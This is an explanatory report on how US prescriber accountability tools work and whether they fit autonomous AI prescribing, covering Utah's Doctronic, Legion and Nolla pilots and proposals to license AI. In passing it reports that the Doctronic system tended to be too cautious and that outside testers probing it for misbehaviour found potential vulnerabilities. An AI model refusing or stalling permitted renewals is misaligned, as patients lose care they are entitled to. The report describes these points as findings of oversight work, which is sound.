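# Can accountability rules built for individual prescribers govern autonomous AI?

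## How prescribers are held accountable today

In the United States, the power to prescribe medicines belongs to individual people. Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants hold it under state licences and are personally accountable for how they use it. They can be held to account by the state board that licensed them, the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the hospitals where they work, and the civil courts.

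In 2013 a physician in Bakersfield, California, refilled a patient's opioid prescription although he knew the patient had recently overdosed. The Medical Board of California publicly reprimanded him for "gross and repeated negligence" and ordered him to take a prescribing course (23ABC, *Local physiatrist certificate reprimanded after refilling patient's opioid prescriptions following overdose*). A board can go further and suspend or revoke a licence, and a patient harmed by a careless refill can sue.

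AI systems have begun to renew prescriptions under waivers of state rules. An autonomous AI prescriber, which issues or renews prescriptions without a clinician approving each one, could make the same mistake as the physician in Bakersfield, but it is much less clear whom a board would then question, retrain or suspend. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, said that state boards would have to work out who is responsible when AI harms a patient. The answer depends on what the existing rules do and how they work.

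### Permission to prescribe

Physicians need a licence from each state in which they practise. According to *About Physician Licensure*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, every board requires a medical degree, a pass in a national examination and at least one year of supervised postgraduate training. Some boards require two or three years. Most physicians train for longer, because specialty residencies last about three to seven years. During residency they usually work under a training permit, which lets them practise only under supervision within their programme.

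The main examination has three parts, which candidates take at different points in their training. According to USMLE, its owners introduced it in 1992 so that all newly licensed MDs would have passed the same test, whatever school or country they came from. Many boards limit the number of attempts. They also check each applicant's work history, health, criminal convictions and past malpractice settlements.

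The resulting licence covers what FSMB calls the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", with no restriction to a specialty. Other professions have a narrower scope of practice, meaning the acts, patients and degree of independence that a licence covers. Their scope often depends on an agreement with a supervising or collaborating physician, according to a table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* For controlled drugs, DEA's *Mid-Level Practitioners by State* treats nurse practitioners and physician assistants as individual practitioners, but only where their state authorises them to dispense such drugs.

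Physicians face lighter checks once they are licensed. They renew their licences every one or two years, and nearly all states require them to show that they have taken continuing education courses. Renewal generally does not require retaking the licensing examination. Specialty boards test knowledge periodically, but a physician can hold a licence without specialty certification.

A licence also stops at the state line. An agreement among 43 states has made it faster to obtain additional licences, though physicians still need a separate one for each state, according to AMA's *Medical licensing requirements*. One North Carolina physician saw six Mississippi residents at his office in Charlotte and sent their prescriptions to pharmacies in Mississippi, where he had never held a licence. Mississippi's board ordered him to stop practising there, and North Carolina's board then reprimanded him,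 as NCMB's *Adverse Actions Report May-June 2026* (2026) records. (NCMB is the North Carolina Medical Board, whose published cases are unusually detailed.)

Hospitals add a narrower check, called credentialing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019) requires the medical staff of hospitals that take part in Medicare to examine each candidate's credentials, appraise members periodically and set criteria for the privileges each practitioner receives. A surgeon might have privileges for one operation but not another. The hospital can withdraw privileges over safety concerns without waiting for the state board. But a physician who works only from an office or by video may never go through this process.

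To prescribe controlled drugs, which include opioids and many stimulants and sedatives, a practitioner needs a DEA registration as well as a state licence. A federal notice on GovInfo explains that the DEA registers practitioners whom their state has authorised, and may suspend or revoke the registration of those who lose that authority. To decide whether a registration serves the public interest, the agency considers the state board's recommendation, the applicant's experience and conviction record, and compliance with drug laws, according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021).

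The federal rule on controlled drugs is worded in personal terms. A valid prescription must come from "an individual practitioner acting in the usual course of his professional practice" (eCFR, *Purpose of issue of prescription*, 2026). That practitioner is responsible for proper prescribing. The pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility" and faces penalties for knowingly filling a prescription that falls outside professional treatment. Most routine renewals, such as those for blood pressure tablets, involve no controlled drug and so depend only on the state licence.

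### Complaint, investigation and sanction

Medical boards rely heavily on complaints and reports from patients, colleagues, hospitals, government agencies and other boards. In the process described by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the board first decides whether the alleged conduct could justify discipline. If so, it notifies the physician and gathers evidence, and the case ends in either a settlement or a formal hearing and an order. According to the North Carolina Medical Board's *Disciplinary Process*, a case in that state typically becomes public when the board issues charges or signs a settlement, called a consent order.

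The physician has a right to due process throughout. If a physician puts patients at immediate risk, for example by being drunk at work, the board can impose an emergency suspension while it investigates. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists the measures boards can use in other cases. The mildest are letters of concern and reprimands. Boards can also impose fines, compulsory courses, probation or limits on the licence, such as a ban on prescribing. The most severe measures are suspending or revoking the licence.

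The North Carolina Medical Board (NCMB) had 65,005 licensees in 2025 and opened a record 3,938 cases, about one for every 17 licensees, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Of these, 535 chiefly alleged substandard prescribing, about one for every 120 licensees. Few cases end in public discipline. The board closed 3,842 cases over the year, and NCMB's *Adverse Actions Report November-December 2025* (2025) lists 20 actions for those two months, including two suspensions and no revocations.

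One of those suspensions shows both the system's reach and its slowness. The state health department had reported a physician to the board in 2017, 2020 and 2024, and had identified him as among the top 2% of opioid prescribers. He completed the courses on opioid prescribing that the board required, but his prescribing did not improve enough. A review of five patients found that he had failed to confirm diagnoses that would justify the drugs, document physical examinations or order the necessary tests. In November 2025, eight years after the first report, the board suspended him indefinitely and barred him from seeking reinstatement for at least two years.

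Another physician completed 44 hours of training on controlled drugs and record-keeping in 2024, at the board's request. In February 2025, the board checked the state's prescription database and found that he was still monitoring patients poorly. It reprimanded him in May 2026 and required him to have a practice monitor. Training is easy to order and count, but a board learns more from the follow-up check.

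Single errors can bring discipline as well. An emergency physician prescribed baclofen, a muscle relaxant, to a 70-year-old woman with end-stage kidney disease. He had looked up the drug and found no specific warning about patients on dialysis. She suffered baclofen toxicity and a cardiac arrest, and the board reprimanded him and ordered six hours of training, according to NCMB's *Adverse Actions Report March-April 2026* (2026). In a case from NCMB's *Adverse Actions Report January-February 2025* (2025), a physician assistant raised two patients' testosterone doses without follow-up tests, and one of them overdosed. The board again issued a reprimand and ordered training.

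Boards also expect physicians to explain their actions. In May 2024 the North Carolina board asked a physician for a written account of her part in a delivery after which the baby died. The board received it in July 2025, and its public letter of concern described the delay at length. Physicians can also be blamed for what their staff do. After a nurse left 36 centimetres of surgical drain inside a patient, the board reprimanded the supervising physician, whom it held "responsible for the actions and omissions of his clinical staff".

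### The permanent record and the lawsuit

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) partly to prevent physicians who lose a licence in one state from simply moving to another. Medical boards, hospitals, malpractice insurers and the DEA must report specified actions and payments within 30 days, and the entries stay on file permanently unless corrected or voided, according to NPDB's *Chapter E*. Hospitals must consult the data bank when a practitioner applies to join the staff and every two years afterwards, according to NPDB's *Hospitals*. FSMB runs a separate service that alerts boards within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of their licensees.

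When states share these records, one state's decision can affect a doctor's licence in another. New Mexico refused a surgeon a licence in 2021 over doubts about her competence in general surgery, and Missouri refused her the next year because New Mexico had. Georgia and Tennessee limited her to non-surgical critical care, and North Carolina did the same in June 2026.

None of this pays the patient anything. To get compensation, the patient has to bring a malpractice claim and show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably prudent clinician would do in the same circumstances) and thereby caused an injury. Many claims end in a settlement, often paid by an insurer. Some policies let the insurer settle without consulting the physician and without any finding of fault, which is one reason FSMB calls malpractice claims an unreliable measure of competence.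 Boards still use them as a warning sign, and some open an investigation after a set number of settlements.

A malpractice payment report to the data bank concerns a particular practitioner, never an organisation, and both the written claim and any settlement release or final judgment must identify that practitioner. If a patient claims against a company alone and the company pays, the payment produces no malpractice report, which matters for any system in which companies do more of the work.

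The corporate practice ban deals with companies more directly, through state rules that stop companies not owned by clinicians from practising medicine or controlling clinical judgment. The rules differ a good deal between states, but their rationale is that an owner who profits from each prescription should not be able to tell the prescriber what to write. A 2026 letter of concern from the North Carolina board describes this kind of pressure, although the board did not present it as a case under the ban. A clinic's owner, who was not a licensed physician, authorised staff to give one patient a drug injection meant for another. The clinic then asked a nurse practitioner to write a new prescription to cover the gap, and she refused. The board sent the letter to the supervising physician, and the owner had no medical licence for it to act on.

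### What the tools are for

These tools overlap so much that it is easy to treat them as one thing called accountability. They do at least six different jobs.

Standard setting means deciding what a prescriber must be able to do, both before entering practice and during it. Deterrence aims to prevent misconduct by making the expected penalty outweigh the gain, though how well medical discipline achieves this is an empirical question. Incapacitation prevents further harm by taking away the prescriber's power to act, so a suspension can protect patients even from someone whom neither a reprimand nor any other penalty would deter.

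Loyalty to the patient means keeping other interests, above all money, out of the decision. Boards enforce this duty too. North Carolina reprimanded a physician in March 2026 after he settled government allegations that a laboratory had paid him improperly for using only its services, though he denied liability. Answerability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision and face the consequences. Compensation is money for the injured patient.

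| Tool | Who applies it | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, examinations, supervised training | Schools, examiners, state boards | Standard setting |
| State licence and scope of practice | State legislatures and boards | Standard setting, incapacitation |
| Hospital credentialing | Hospital medical staff and governing body | Standard setting, incapacitation within the hospital |
| DEA registration | DEA | Deterrence and incapacitation for controlled drugs |
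| Board investigation and discipline | State boards | Answerability, deterrence, incapacitation, loyalty |
| National Practitioner Data Bank | Federal government, with reports from boards, hospitals and insurers | Incapacitation across state lines, deterrence |
| Malpractice suit | Patients, courts, insurers | Compensation, answerability, deterrence |
| Corporate practice ban | States | Loyalty |

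Compensation depends almost entirely on the malpractice suit. Incapacitation appears in five rows, but most of those ultimately depend on the state licence. The DEA can act once the licence is gone, and the data bank can only pass on decisions a board or hospital has already made.

### What the tools assume about the prescriber

All of these arrangements grew up around human beings, and they take certain facts about human beings for granted.

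Accountability rules for prescribers assume that one identifiable person stands behind each prescription. Boards react sharply when that assumption fails. A South Carolina physician gave blank, pre-signed prescriptions to his then wife, a physician assistant, who used them to prescribe drugs, including opioids, to patients while he was away. The state suspended him temporarily and then restricted his prescribing. The National Practitioner Data Bank also accepts reports on dead practitioners, because a fraudster could take over a dead physician's identity.

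A prescriber also has a career and an income to lose. A physician typically spends seven years or more in medical school and residency, and losing a licence can wipe out much of the benefit of that training. The threat is weaker against someone who has already stopped working. One North Carolina obstetrician retired in 2017, kept a prescription pad and wrote prescriptions for himself and his family for years. When the board reprimanded him in 2026, he no longer had a practice that a reprimand could damage.

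A physician can see only so many patients in a day, so a bad habit causes harm gradually, and regulators who wait for complaints have some chance of noticing it. Investigators can judge a physician's habits from a small sample of records. In both the opioid suspension and another North Carolina prescribing case from late 2025, the board's review covered five patients.

Finally, a prescriber is one person and cannot be copied. Suspending a physician's licence stops all of that physician's practice in the state at once, and other states can find out where the physician goes next. One physician's mistaken belief about baclofen also does not appear overnight in thousands of other clinics, and a corrective course fixes it only in that physician.

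## What Utah's AI prescribing pilots changed

Utah was the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The state signed a contract with each company and promised not to enforce certain rules for a limited time, but it did not give the system a licence. Each company accepted limits on its system and agreed to report the results.

The programme is a regulatory sandbox, in which a government temporarily waives some rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the Utah legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also agree to any waiver. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The Division enforces Utah's licensing laws and the medical board advises it, whereas North Carolina's board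 disciplines physicians itself.

### The waivers for Doctronic

The first prescribing contract went to Doctronic, a company founded in 2023 that offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The pilot began in December, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

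The central waiver allows Doctronic's system to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents at licensed pharmacies. The Division promised not to treat this as unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreement. It also relaxed the telehealth rules so the system does not have to keep a medical record for each patient, but Doctronic agreed to log every decision and keep the log available for review.

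A renewal can carry the name of a licensed clinician who had no part in the decision, and another waiver protects that clinician. The Division agreed not to discipline clinicians who rely on the system and serve only as the named prescriber, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or other providers. The waiver therefore doesn't protect a physician who takes over a case and speaks to the patient. It does cover unprofessional conduct, which an earlier text of the Utah Code defined to include prescribing without enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications.

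Utah's named prescribers are in a similar position to the South Carolina physician who pre-signed prescriptions for his wife, though the drugs are safer and the state agreed to the arrangement in advance.

Utah could not waive federal law, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

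### From request to renewal

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, from ibuprofen and vitamin D to antidepressants, blood thinners and heart drugs. It excludes controlled drugs, injectables and short-course antibiotics. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it, but it cannot start a treatment or change a dose.

Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore. They first create an account, prove their identity through an outside company and upload a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the photo. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

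The chatbot asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal and sends it to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Complex or unclear cases go to a physician, and both the patient and the pharmacist can ask for a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

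### Review, reporting and insurance

Physicians supervise the system less closely as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement requires physicians to check renewals for 250 patients in total, across all the drugs. Some drugs may therefore reach the second phase before a physician has checked any of their renewals. Dinsmore's article describes a much stricter rule that does not appear in the agreement, under which physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. With nine classes on the drug list, that would have meant 2,250 checks.

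A physician approves every renewal during the first phase, so the system becomes an autonomous AI prescriber only when the second phase begins. The agreement lists the measures for deciding when to make that move, such as how often the physician and the system agree, but it sets no score that the system must reach. The Office therefore decides largely by its own judgment.

Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report with the numbers of renewals approved and refused, the rate of agreement with physicians, and any complaints. It must also report any patient harm it becomes aware of. A final report, due within 30 days of the pilot's end, must cover injuries and lawsuits.

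If the company breaks its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and the Division can enforce the ordinary rules again. The Office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah shows how states should regulate AI in healthcare* (2026) stated that companies such as Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's clinical decisions. The signed agreement has no insurance clause, though Doctronic may well hold a policy. The agreement does require Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" and to protect the state against claims arising from the pilot.

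### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter to the Office. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

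The complaint about consultation is hard to dismiss because Doctronic's own proposal, which is part of the agreement, promised to share its performance results with the state medical board and described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division and the Office did not deny launching the pilot without the board. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and that the Office's director had explained it at the board's March meeting. They also described the board's role as advisory and objected in a footnote that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

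They mainly argued that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician was reviewing every renewal. That addresses the board's concern about patients being treated in April 2026, but not its concern about the pilot's design, which removes prior review after 250 patients and most review after 1,250. In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call for suspension.

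### The state revises its terms

Two weeks after the exchange, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a series of changes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The longest part of the memo deals with critics' point that the system does not need to see the patient's health record.

A full record can show recent laboratory results, blood pressure, hospital notes and diagnoses the patient has not mentioned, such as new kidney disease. Pharmacy records do not reliably show any of this. Baclofen, the drug in the North Carolina dialysis case, is on Doctronic's list. The physician in that case knew about the kidney disease but not the danger of the drug. Doctronic's system could fail because it has no record of the kidney disease, even with the warning in its guidelines.

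The Office nevertheless decided not to require access to records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. The Office also pointed out that human prescribers often work with little information. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never seen, busy clinics approve refills in batches, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records.

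The memo concedes that this comparison is imperfect because, for instance, an emergency physician can examine the patient, and a missing record matters most in long-term illness. The comparison also leaves out a difference in accountability. A physician who approves refills carelessly can face discipline, but Utah has waived that discipline for Doctronic's named prescribers. As a compromise, the Office requires Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and to note the reason if they decline.

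The Office also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs:

- Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list.
- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

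The same memo describes the original list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with these proposals. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about several of the drugs in public comments. They therefore had some influence on the contract, even though the state refused to suspend the pilot.

The most serious problem was in Doctronic's terms of service. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but in the terms the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees, which would be $200 for a patient who paid only for $4 renewals.

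The Office feared that a court might read these terms as limiting Doctronic's duty of care. It reasoned that a company issuing prescriptions was exercising the kind of judgment that exposes physicians to malpractice claims. About five months into the pilot, it therefore proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting the renewal service from the cap and from the denial of a doctor–patient relationship.

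The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical board, lists updated liability terms, better access to records and the removal of one drug among the improvements to the pilot.

### Early results

Doctronic's proposal for the pilot cited *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, in which Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues compared the system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. But Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

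The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave an update about three months after launch in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analysed the cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

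According to the slides for the medical board, clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and the system tended to be too cautious. The state has since started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to check Doctronic's data.

These results are encouraging but limited. Neither the update nor the slides give the number of renewals, the share that went to a physician or the actual rate of agreement, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The lack of serious incidents is also weak evidence about autonomous prescribing, because a physician was approving every renewal at the time of the update. Patients harmed by a drug may also not connect the harm with the renewal, and Doctronic can report only the cases it hears about.

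The pilot also progressed slowly and was still in its first phase on 21 April, about four months after it began. Either it had not yet reached 250 patients, or the Office was not ready to let it advance.

### Psychiatric renewals and first prescriptions

Utah signed a contract with Legion Health in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Legion's system renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as SSRI antidepressants, but cannot renew controlled drugs, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Patients must be stable, under a psychiatrist's treatment plan and free of psychiatric hospital stays for the past year, as PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reported. A case goes to a clinician if the patient shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

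According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before anything goes to the pharmacy, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

Doctronic's list also includes several SSRIs, but its agreement sets no such targets and has no rule about recent psychiatric hospital stays. Because the two companies have separate contracts, they must follow different rules when renewing an antidepressant, whereas two physicians with the same licence would follow the same ones.

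In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot goes further than the renewal pilots because the system starts treatment. Patients with mild-to-moderate acne scan their face and fill in a medical history in Nolla Health's $4.99-a-month app. The system grades the acne and recommends one of eight topical drugs. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness.

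News reports disagreed about the role of physicians. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must review every case, while TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) described a system prescribing "without direct human oversight". Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to use the oversight methods in its own proposal. The body of the contract does not require a physician to review every case.

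TechSpot's article describes three stages of review. Physicians review the first 100 prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, physicians review at least 10% each month. If so, WBAP's version is right only for the first two stages, and up to 90% of later prescriptions could go unreviewed by a physician.

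The state had evidently learned from Doctronic's terms of service. Nolla may not use its terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and it had to submit them for review before launch. In other ways the new contract is looser. Doctronic's agreement preserves all legal remedies for anyone harmed, while Nolla's clause refers to people who are "physically harmed" and makes an exception for the relief the state has granted. Nolla may also advertise products to its patients if it labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship, whereas Doctronic may not use patient data for advertising.

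By December 2026 Doctronic, Legion and Nolla were at different points in their pilots. Nolla's system was prescribing for some patients in October, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and its 12 months run from launch. Legion's year lasts until about March 2027. Doctronic's first year ended on 24 October 2026. Two weeks earlier, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still counted it among the state's pilots. Its agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months if the Office approves.

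### What remained of the old system

The pilots kept some of the ordinary accountability tools, suspended others and replaced the suspended ones with contract terms. Entries in the table refer to the Doctronic agreement unless they name another company.

| Tool | Position in the pilot | Contract term in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, examinations, supervised training | Not required of the system | Safety plan, then physician review that shrinks in stages |
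| State licence and scope of practice | Waived for the system | Drug list, exclusions and rules for passing cases to a physician |
| Hospital credentialing | Not relevant, since patients use a website | None |
| DEA registration | Not relevant, since controlled drugs are excluded | None |
| Discipline | Waived for the system and for clinicians who only lend their name | The Office's power to demand a plan or end the agreement |
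| National Practitioner Data Bank | Unchanged, but a payment by a company alone produces no malpractice report | Monthly and final reports to the Office |
| Malpractice suit | In force | Ban on liability disclaimers in Nolla's contract |
| Corporate practice ban | Not among the rules waived | Limits on selling patient data and on advertising |

The contract is stronger than a licence in that it is easier to revoke. Utah's Office can end Doctronic's authority just by giving notice, whereas North Carolina took eight years to suspend one opioid prescriber.

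The contract is weaker when a single decision goes wrong. A medical board can require a physician to account for one prescription and discipline them for it. Utah's Office can demand fuller reports and a plan from Doctronic, but the agreement does not provide for a fine or reprimand. The clinician whose name is on the prescription may also know nothing about the patient.

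## The case for licensing AI as a health care provider

Utah's pilots run on temporary contracts, each with its own terms. Some physicians, policy researchers and lobbyists want a more permanent arrangement that would require AI to be licensed, with entry requirements, a defined scope, monitoring and discipline. They disagree about who or what should hold the licence. One proposal would license the AI system itself, while a model act for state legislatures would license the company that runs it. A bill in Congress would let AI count as a "practitioner" under federal drug law.

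### Why product approval fits badly

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much medical software as a device and reviews it before sale. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools in this way, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. In November 2025 Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that this process does not suit general-purpose AI. Dattani's *From Software to Practitioner* (2025) summarises their three reasons:

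- Device review assumes a fixed product, but developers keep updating generative models, so the version in use may differ from the one the agency reviewed. Manufacturers can get some future changes approved in advance, but Bressman and his co-authors consider such plans too rigid.
- A device has a label stating what it is for. A general-purpose model might read a scan, work out a dose and counsel a patient, and nobody can list all its uses beforehand.
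- Device law expects one manufacturer to be in control. One company may build a model, another may adapt it for medicine and others may supply plug-ins.

Suppose a renewal system handles baclofen safely for dialysis patients at launch, and an update six months later makes it miss the danger. A single review before launch cannot catch that error, but repeated tests and monitoring might. Medical licensing already regulates people who do many tasks and whose practice keeps changing. A physician's licence covers all of medicine, and no state approves each new drug the physician learns to use.

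David Blumenthal, a Harvard health policy scholar, and Bakul Patel, a regulatory director at Google, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. According to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026), they called device frameworks "ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI and proposed supervised practice and regular assessments. Google develops such AI, so it has a stake in the outcome.

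Supporters also argue that patients need the extra capacity AI would provide. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made this case in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, 2026). Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the number of clinicians limits how much tools for existing clinicians can help. Closing a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians would require AI that handles some care with little or no supervision.

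Emanuel and his co-authors went further in an August 2026 opinion piece. They expected "superior autonomous AI" to be ready for some medical work by 2030 and argued that keeping humans in the loop may worsen results, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). If they are right, requiring a clinician to approve every decision would harm some patients, and regulators would need another way to supervise the AI.

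Medical boards do little routine checking of physicians once they are licensed, which weakens the comparison between physicians and AI. Supporters of licensing AI would have to add most of the continuing oversight that makes the idea attractive.

### Licensing the system

Bressman and his co-authors based their licensing proposal on the supervised practice of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A developer would apply for a core licence for its base model and specify the competencies the model needs for its intended work. The model would first have to pass technical tests, which they call AI national board examinations, of those competencies.

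The AI system would then enter a "residency", a supervised pilot in a health system accredited for the purpose. According to Penn LDI's summary, the resulting licence would define what the system could do, for which patients and with how much autonomy, with guidance on how clinicians should supervise each function. A hospital could allow the system to do less than the licence permits, and could switch it off if local results fell below a threshold. Each year the system would take updated tests, and a board would review its clinical performance.

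A digital licensing board would also handle complaints. It could put a system on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. A successful patch could correct a mistake in every clinic using the system, whereas a remedial course helps only the physician who takes it.

Liability would depend on the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, while the developer would become liable for lower-risk work in which the system had more autonomy. Bressman's group hopes this clear division would help a market for AI insurance develop.

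Ideally, a new federal board would run the whole scheme. Failing that, the FDA could assess systems before they enter practice and state medical boards could discipline them, with a federal body to keep standards consistent. Developers would then not have to apply to 50 separate authorities.

The journal's accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal a "clever thought experiment". It identified two practical problems: defining who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise.

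The first problem is that the core licence proposed by Bressman's group needs a single applicant, though the group criticises device law for assuming a single manufacturer. If a telehealth company adapts a licensed base model and the adapted version starts making unsafe renewals, the board would have to decide whether to discipline the base model, the adapted version or both. Local checks by hospitals would help, but patients who use a website may never deal with a hospital.

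### A federal office for clinical AI

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the US Department of Health and Human Services. Congress would create the office, and fees from developers would fund it. The office would certify autonomous systems against standards written with help from specialty boards and the organizations that accredit residencies and hospitals.

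Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases.

If the AI performed well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that clinic, and the office would have to renew the licence every one or two years. In Bergman's example, the AI might take histories and recommend next steps but could not prescribe without a clinician. That is less authority than Utah's contract gives Doctronic's system in the pilot's second phase. Doctronic has been slow to use that authority. A clinician was still authorising every request in November 2026, according to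 Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026).

The clinic would also carry responsibility. Bergman cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning tool, as proof that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. Institutions would therefore have to test the AI locally, monitor it and report harm.

The main reason for a federal office is that states are already writing different rules. Tanner reported that legislators introduced more than 280 health care AI bills in the first half of 2026, and that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July. Federal certification would bind the states, so a developer would not have to prove its system's competence again in each one.

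States would still regulate scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. A state could presumably accept that a system is competent and still forbid it to prescribe. The office would therefore remove duplicate testing but leave some differences between states.

### Letting AI count as a practitioner

The bill in Congress is much narrower. Federal law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" before a pharmacy dispenses a prescription medicine. H.R. 238 would add AI and machine learning technology to the definition of that practitioner, according to the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). The technology would have to meet both of these conditions:

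- It has authority, under a statute of the state involved, to prescribe the drug involved.
- The FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it under section 510(k), 513, 515 or 564 of the federal drug and device law.

The four sections cover different routes to market. Section 510(k) is for devices that are substantially equivalent to existing ones, and section 513 includes a route for new devices of low or moderate risk. Section 515 covers full approval of high-risk devices. Section 564 covers emergency authorisation, which can be granted on weaker evidence.

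The bill treats the technology as the practitioner, but creates no licence, examination or disciplinary process and doesn't specify who pays for harm. Other law, mainly state law, would govern those matters. The bill also keeps device review as a condition of entry, so it does not solve the problem that Bressman's group identified.

Utah's pilots might not qualify under the bill. The FDA's signal that it does not plan to intervene is not an approval, and a court might not accept a temporary contract as authority to prescribe under a state statute. The new definition would apply to only one subsection of drug law and would leave the separate federal rules on controlled drugs unchanged.

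PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) shows that H.R. 238 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law first. An earlier bill with the same wording, in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (2023), did not become law.

### Licensing the company

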